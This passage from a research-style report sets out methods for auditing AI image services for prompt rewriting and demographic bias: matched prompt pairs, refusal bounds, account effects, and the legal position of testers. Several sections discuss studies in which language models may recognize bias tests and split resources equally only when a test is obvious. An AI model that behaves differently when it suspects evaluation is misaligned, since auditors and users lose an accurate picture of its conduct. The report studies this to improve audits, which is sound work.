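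The researchers then tested whether the added words changed the pictures. They ran both the original and the revised GPT-Image prompts for the United States, Britain, Australia and India through two open generators that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, keeping all other settings the same. A vision-language model described each image, and the researchers used McNemar's test to compare how often a word appeared in the descriptions for the two versions of each prompt.

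For each generator, 13 to 15 words were significantly more common with the revised prompts, and only one or two were less common. The outback and kangaroos became typical of images of Australia only after rewriting, and so did pubs and cobblestones for Britain. India was a partial exception, because the generators produced bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts, while the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

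Urman and colleagues call this a "matched-pair design", and it is the closest published work to the route pairs described earlier. It shows convincingly that the revised text can cause stereotyped images. However, the open generators stand in for OpenAI's own, which might respond differently to the same words. This part of the study also covers only four countries and English prompts, apart from a smaller follow-up on Switzerland. The follow-up found that rewriting had an effect beyond that of language.

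For the three commercial services in the study, only 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished the images of a place were also distinctive in its revised prompts. An auditor who saw only the images and attributed every unexpected object to a rewriter would therefore often have been wrong, even though all three services rewrote prompts.

All of this evidence depended on companies disclosing the revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image service, but dropped it because developers could no longer get its revised prompts. The service is now a candidate for a matched-pair audit. Images saved while the revised prompts were still available would be especially useful, because an auditor could check which pairs detected the rewriting then before testing the current service.

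Studies that examined only images have not established what caused the differences they found. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* generated 3,200 images with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and a Gemini model, and found a large gender gap between "an individual" and "someone" in the OpenAI images. Two months later, Urman and colleagues obtained revised prompts from the same OpenAI model. Repeating the gender test and collecting the revised prompts could show whether "someone" had become "a woman" before the prompt reached the generator.

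Complaints from users are harder still to interpret. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a September 2025 complaint about Adobe's Firefly from a user who wanted historical illustrations and got unwanted mixtures of people despite explicit instructions. A rule like the one OpenAI described for DALL-E 2 would not have changed such a prompt. Firefly may have used a cruder rule, or its generator may have failed to follow the instructions. An auditor could first request the same historical scene many times with the ethnicity stated and many times without. If stating it made no difference, the auditor would next need to find out whether Firefly could draw the requested people in a simpler scene.

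## How a live service can distort the audit

An auditor who tested DALL-E 3 throughout December 2023 and January 2024 would probably have tested two versions of the service, because OpenAI removed ChatGPT's diversity rule at some point in those weeks. Companies change live services, sometimes for only some users, and a chat service may also adapt to each person. Any of this can make the results differ for two prompts that the service treats alike, or hide a real difference in treatment.

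### Updates during the audit

Companies often update a model without changing its name. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), a study of bias in language models, therefore used dated versions where possible, but some models had none.

An update can also affect requests unrelated to its purpose. Gao and colleagues used a test that compares two sets of a language model's outputs. They gave a Llama model a little extra training on computer code, and even after a single pass through the new data, the test detected a change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time.

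Suppose an auditor requests 200 images of "a firefighter" on Monday and 200 of "a firefighter at dusk" on Tuesday. Overnight, the company updates the generator, and the share of women rises from 30% to 45% for both prompts. The audit shows a gap of 15 percentage points between the prompts, although they would have produced the same share of women if run on the same day.

To avoid this, the auditor can send the two prompts in each pair within a minute or so of each other, tossing a coin to decide which goes first. A sudden update can then come between the two prompts of only one pair. The coin toss matters because some services may switch to a cheaper model after heavy use, which would affect whichever prompt always came second.

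Even with this precaution, the auditor may average results from two versions of the service and report a gap that neither version produces. In the earlier firefighter example, the plain prompt gave 35 points more women than the "Asian" prompt with the rewriting rule in place, and 5 points fewer without it. If the company dropped the rule halfway through the audit, the average gap would be 15 points.

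Repeating the same placebo pairs every day helps reveal such changes. The difference within a placebo pair should stay small, but if the share of women jumps for both prompts, the service has probably changed. With 20 images a day, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so only a very large change would stand out overnight. Comparing the week before a suspected update with the week after, at 140 images each, gives a standard error of about 6 points for the difference. The auditor could also apply the test by Gao and colleagues to the two weeks of images, which might detect changes in features nobody had thought to count.

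**Staged tests**, in which a company tries a new version on some of its users, cause a similar problem. If the auditor sends the two prompts in a pair from different accounts and only one account is in the test, a difference caused by the new version can look like an effect of the wording. The auditor should therefore send both prompts from each account.

One account is also too few to show what users in general get. If a trial covers 10% of users, there is a 59% chance that none of five randomly chosen accounts will be in it, and a 12% chance that none of 20 will. Pairs from the same account may share a version, so they aren't independent. The auditor can calculate a gap for each account and average those gaps, as Kline and colleagues did with the jobs at each company.

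### Memory and account history

In a chat service, the language model that rewrites a prompt may also receive the user's earlier messages or saved facts about the user. If an auditor asks for "an Asian firefighter" and then, in the same conversation, for "a firefighter", the model may carry "Asian" over into the second prompt.

With the numbers from the firefighter example, the plain prompt gives 50% women when it comes first. If it comes second and the service treats it as another request for an Asian firefighter, it gives 15%. With the order chosen at random, the plain prompt averages 32.5%, and the gap between the two prompts falls from 35 points to 17.5. The auditor can detect this by calculating the gap separately for each order, since it would be 35 points when the plain prompt came first and zero when it came second.

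Starting a new conversation for every request prevents most of this, and turning off memory or using fresh accounts prevents more. But even a fresh account has a history after a few requests, so each account should send both prompts equally often. The accounts should also have the same country, language and subscription level where possible.

Results from fresh accounts may not apply to people who have used the service for years. To find out what those people get, an auditor could ask volunteers among them to send pairs from their own accounts. The volunteers' histories would differ, but those differences wouldn't favor either prompt, because each volunteer would send both.

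Balance is easy to get wrong, even for researchers who are watching for it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested language models on job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In one part of the study, their schedule happened to put Black names on weaker applications. With one version of the instructions, the models gave applicants with Black names an average of 3.01 out of 5 and those with white names 3.43. When the researchers sent each application equally often with Black and white names, the averages were 3.23 and 3.17. An image auditor who alternates between two prompts and also between two accounts would make the same mistake, because every copy of a given prompt would come from the same account.

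### Refusals on one side of a pair

When an image service refuses a request, the auditor has no picture to code, whereas a hiring audit can record an employer's silence as no callback. If the service refuses one prompt in a pair more often than the other, ignoring refusals can make the comparison wrong.

Suppose an auditor sends 200 requests for each of two prompts, with these invented results.

| | "a photo of a lifeguard" | "a photo of an Asian lifeguard" |
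|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0 | 40 |
| Images of women | 100 | 56 |
| Images of men | 100 | 104 |
| Share of women among the images | 50% | 35% |

The gap appears to be 15 points, but the service may have generated an image for every request and then blocked some that showed women in swimwear. If all 40 missing images showed women, the true share of women for the second prompt is 96 out of 200, or 48%. If none did, it is 56 out of 200, or 28%. The gap is therefore between 2 and 22 points.

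More generally, if the service refuses a share f of requests and women appear in a share s of the remaining images, then the share without refusals lies between

(1 − f) × s and (1 − f) × s + f.

These bounds are always f apart, so collecting more images doesn't narrow them. They also don't account for random variation. A gap of 2 points in 200 pairs could easily be due to chance, so the auditor can't conclude from these images that the generator draws fewer women for the second prompt.

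OpenAI's error messages can include the stage at which the service refused a request, which may help to narrow the bounds. A filter that acts before the generator draws anything can't select images by what they show. But if the filter checks the revised prompt, it may still react to a word the rewriter added, such as "female". It is safer to report the wide bounds first and any narrower ones separately, with the assumption behind them.

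The refusals can also be tested for a difference between the prompts. In this example, the service refused only the second prompt in 40 pairs and never refused only the first, so McNemar's statistic is 40² / 40 = 40. That is overwhelming evidence that the service treats the two prompts differently, though a filter is a more obvious explanation than a rewriter. In a route pair, fewer refusals on one route might mean that a rewriter there is softening requests before the filter checks them.

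If an auditor resends each refused prompt until it produces an image, the final set will have 200 images on each side and won't show that any prompts were refused. The auditor should therefore record every attempt and decide before the audit how to treat retries.

### How the form of an audit changes the result

Lukk asked 14 language models to judge 600 requests for financial help, written by hand to resemble appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe. The names suggested the claimants' race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants. When they ranked several requests together, that advantage disappeared, and Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind white ones.

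Lukk also tested whether disguising the audit changed the results. The models had to divide $10,000 among several claimants. In the transparent version, the requests were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, the claimants also described different situations, and Lukk rotated the names among the situations so that the audit could still measure the effect of race or gender.

| | Transparent | Disguised |
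|---|---|---|
| Equal splits by the median model, race test | 100% | 2% |
| Equal splits by the median model, gender test | 100% | 28% |
| Average racial gap | $36 | $121 |
| Average gender gap | $25 | $102 |

The models may have recognized the transparent version as a test, or learned to treat people equally in prompts that look like published bias tests. Lukk also acknowledges a simpler explanation, that equal shares are the right answer when only the names differ. Some of the larger gaps in the disguised version could also be noise. Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of their direction, so random variation in how the models valued different situations would raise the average even without bias.

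Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they paired each of 12 profiles with 40 names. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed.

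The reversal didn't appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points above white ones, about half the difference Lukk found. When they ranked applicants, the difference was 0.008 positions, and the data were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as 0.067. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

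A candidate's place in the list seemed to matter at least as much as the name. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the paper's title overstates the result somewhat.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that models hide a racial preference when a test is obvious. When four profiles differed only in names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time, but they did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether the ties occurred because the models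 recognized the test or because the profiles were otherwise identical, since the two happened together.

The ties also left Vohra and Ravikiran with no gap to compare with the disguised version, so they couldn't check whether disguise increases disparities. The evidence that it does still comes from Lukk's study of charitable requests.

Asking a model whether it noticed an audit is also an unreliable check. When given a list of possible purposes, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised rankings, but also for 74% of placebo rankings that compared no demographic groups. Listing that option seems to have prompted the choice.

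### What carries over to image services

Both studies tested language models that judge people, so extending their results to image services is an inference. The effects of ties and list position probably don't apply, because an auditor normally sends the two prompts in a pair as separate requests. They could matter if the auditor asked for both pictures in one message.

A rewriter that is a language model could in principle recognize an audit, but a short prompt such as "a photo of a firefighter" gives it little evidence of one. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a single profile, essentially none described the request as a fairness test. A simple rule that adds words can't recognize an audit. A language model is more likely to recognize one if the auditor sends a long series of nearly identical prompts in one conversation, which is another reason to start a new conversation for each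 prompt.

The most useful practice to copy is adding a difference of known size and checking whether the audit finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage data. Their analysis measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. An image auditor could write a small program that adds "female" to 30% of prompts before passing them to an open generator, then run the whole audit on that setup. If the audit misses this rewriter, finding nothing on a commercial service is very weak evidence that the service leaves prompts unchanged.

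### When the company knows about the audit

The company's staff might notice an audit even if the rewriter can't detect it. Hundreds of similar prompts from new accounts would be easy to spot in a log. The company could then block those accounts or turn off the rewriter for them. If it turned off the rewriter, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the service doesn't alter ordinary users' prompts.

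In résumé audits, a manager who notices two suspiciously similar résumés may ignore both, or treat the applicants equally in case someone is watching. Either reaction shrinks the measured gap. But that manager usually affects only one of the many jobs tested at a company, while an image company that identifies the auditor's accounts can affect every pair.

Auditors can make an audit harder for the company to detect by spreading their pairs over several weeks, mixing in ordinary requests and recruiting volunteers. A longer audit is more likely to run into an update, but this does little harm if the two prompts in each pair still go out together. Auditors could also send the same pairs from accounts that the company knows belong to researchers. If the volunteers' accounts repeatedly showed a gap and the researchers' accounts didn't, the company might be treating the researchers differently.

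Once an auditor publishes the results, the company may change the service before anyone can repeat the audit. The auditor may have wanted the change, but the company could also correct only the published prompts and leave the rewriting rule in place for everything else.

An auditor could test whether a company had fixed only the prompts it saw by publishing half of them and leaving the full list with a third party. If the gap between matched prompts later disappeared for the published half but remained for the rest, the company probably fixed only what it had seen. If it disappeared for both, the company may have removed the rewriting rule, though it could also have replaced it with one that these pairs don't detect. Saved images, with dates and the exact prompts, would at least let other researchers check the original result.

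### The legal position of testers

U.S. law has protected housing testers since the Supreme Court decided *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). A Black tester and a white tester from a fair-housing organization asked about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. According to their complaint, Havens Realty told the Black tester that nothing was available and the white tester that there were vacancies.

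The Court held that someone in the Black tester's position could sue, even if they never intended to rent and fully expected to be lied to. Congress had given "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, and a false answer violated that right. The white tester had no such claim because the company had told them the truth. The Black tester's own claim as a tester still failed because it was filed after the 180-day deadline.

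This reasoning depends on a right that Congress wrote into housing law. The reasoning would help an auditor sue an image company only if another law gave users a right to know what the company did with their prompts.

Auditors may also worry about being sued or prosecuted, since a service's terms may forbid automated requests or multiple accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in March 2020, two computer scientists planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on hiring websites to see whether race or gender affected the rankings. The sites prohibited false information, so the researchers feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing a computer without authorization.

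The court concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms of service isn't a crime under that law, because few people read such terms, companies can change them at any time, and a broader interpretation would let each website define its own crimes. Under its reading, a user must bypass a real barrier, such as someone else's password, to break the law. The researchers planned to log in with accounts they had created and pay any fees, so they would not be bypassing such a barrier. An image auditor who pays for access and uses their own accounts would be in a similar position.

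However, the protection is limited. The ACLU of DC, which represented the researchers, calls the ruling "just one judge's opinion" on its page *Sandvig v. Barr*. In 2018, the same court thought the law did cover fictitious accounts. The 2020 decision also leaves open whether a company can sue for breach of its terms, and whether researchers would commit a crime by continuing after receiving a letter demanding that they stop. An auditor who asks a company for permission and gets such a letter may therefore be worse off than one who never asked.

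### Research access in Europe

European law may eventually give some researchers information that images cannot provide. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

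*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says that researchers who meet certain criteria can ask a company for data that is already public, and that those who pass a stricter vetting process can request internal data. Only the internal data seems likely to help an auditor much, because prompts and images from private chats aren't normally public. A log of original and revised prompts would show directly whether the service rewrites prompts.

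Researchers might not be able to get such a log. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, while many people use the chat without searching the web. They think the chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Image generation is even further from web search, so a request for revised prompts would probably depend on a similar argument. Researchers would also have to connect the rewriting to a systemic risk, which seems easier for a rule about race and gender than for one that adds warm light.

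Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that the Commission fined X in December 2025 partly because its terms prohibited researchers from independently collecting public information. But an image auditor generates new material instead of collecting public information, so it isn't clear that this decision would protect an audit.

### The burden on other people

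Fictitious job applications take up the time of people who haven't agreed to take part in a study. In the study by Kline and colleagues, employers tried roughly 20,000 times to contact applicants who didn't exist. Some of that time might otherwise have gone to real applicants. Researchers who run such studies have to argue that what they learn about discrimination justifies taking up this time.

An image audit burdens other people much less than an audit of hiring or housing does. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per image, the 390 pairs needed to detect a 10-point difference would cost $78, which the auditor would pay to the company being tested. The extra requests use some electricity and computing power, but no employee has to read them, and no real applicant misses out on a job or an apartment.

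An image audit also involves less deception than an audit of job sites. The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* planned to label every fictitious profile and job posting as fake, so that people using the sites wouldn't waste their time. An image auditor has nobody to warn, because a request for a picture of a firefighter is a real request, whatever the reason for it. The main exception is an audit that uses prompts meant to provoke forbidden images, since the company may have people review them.
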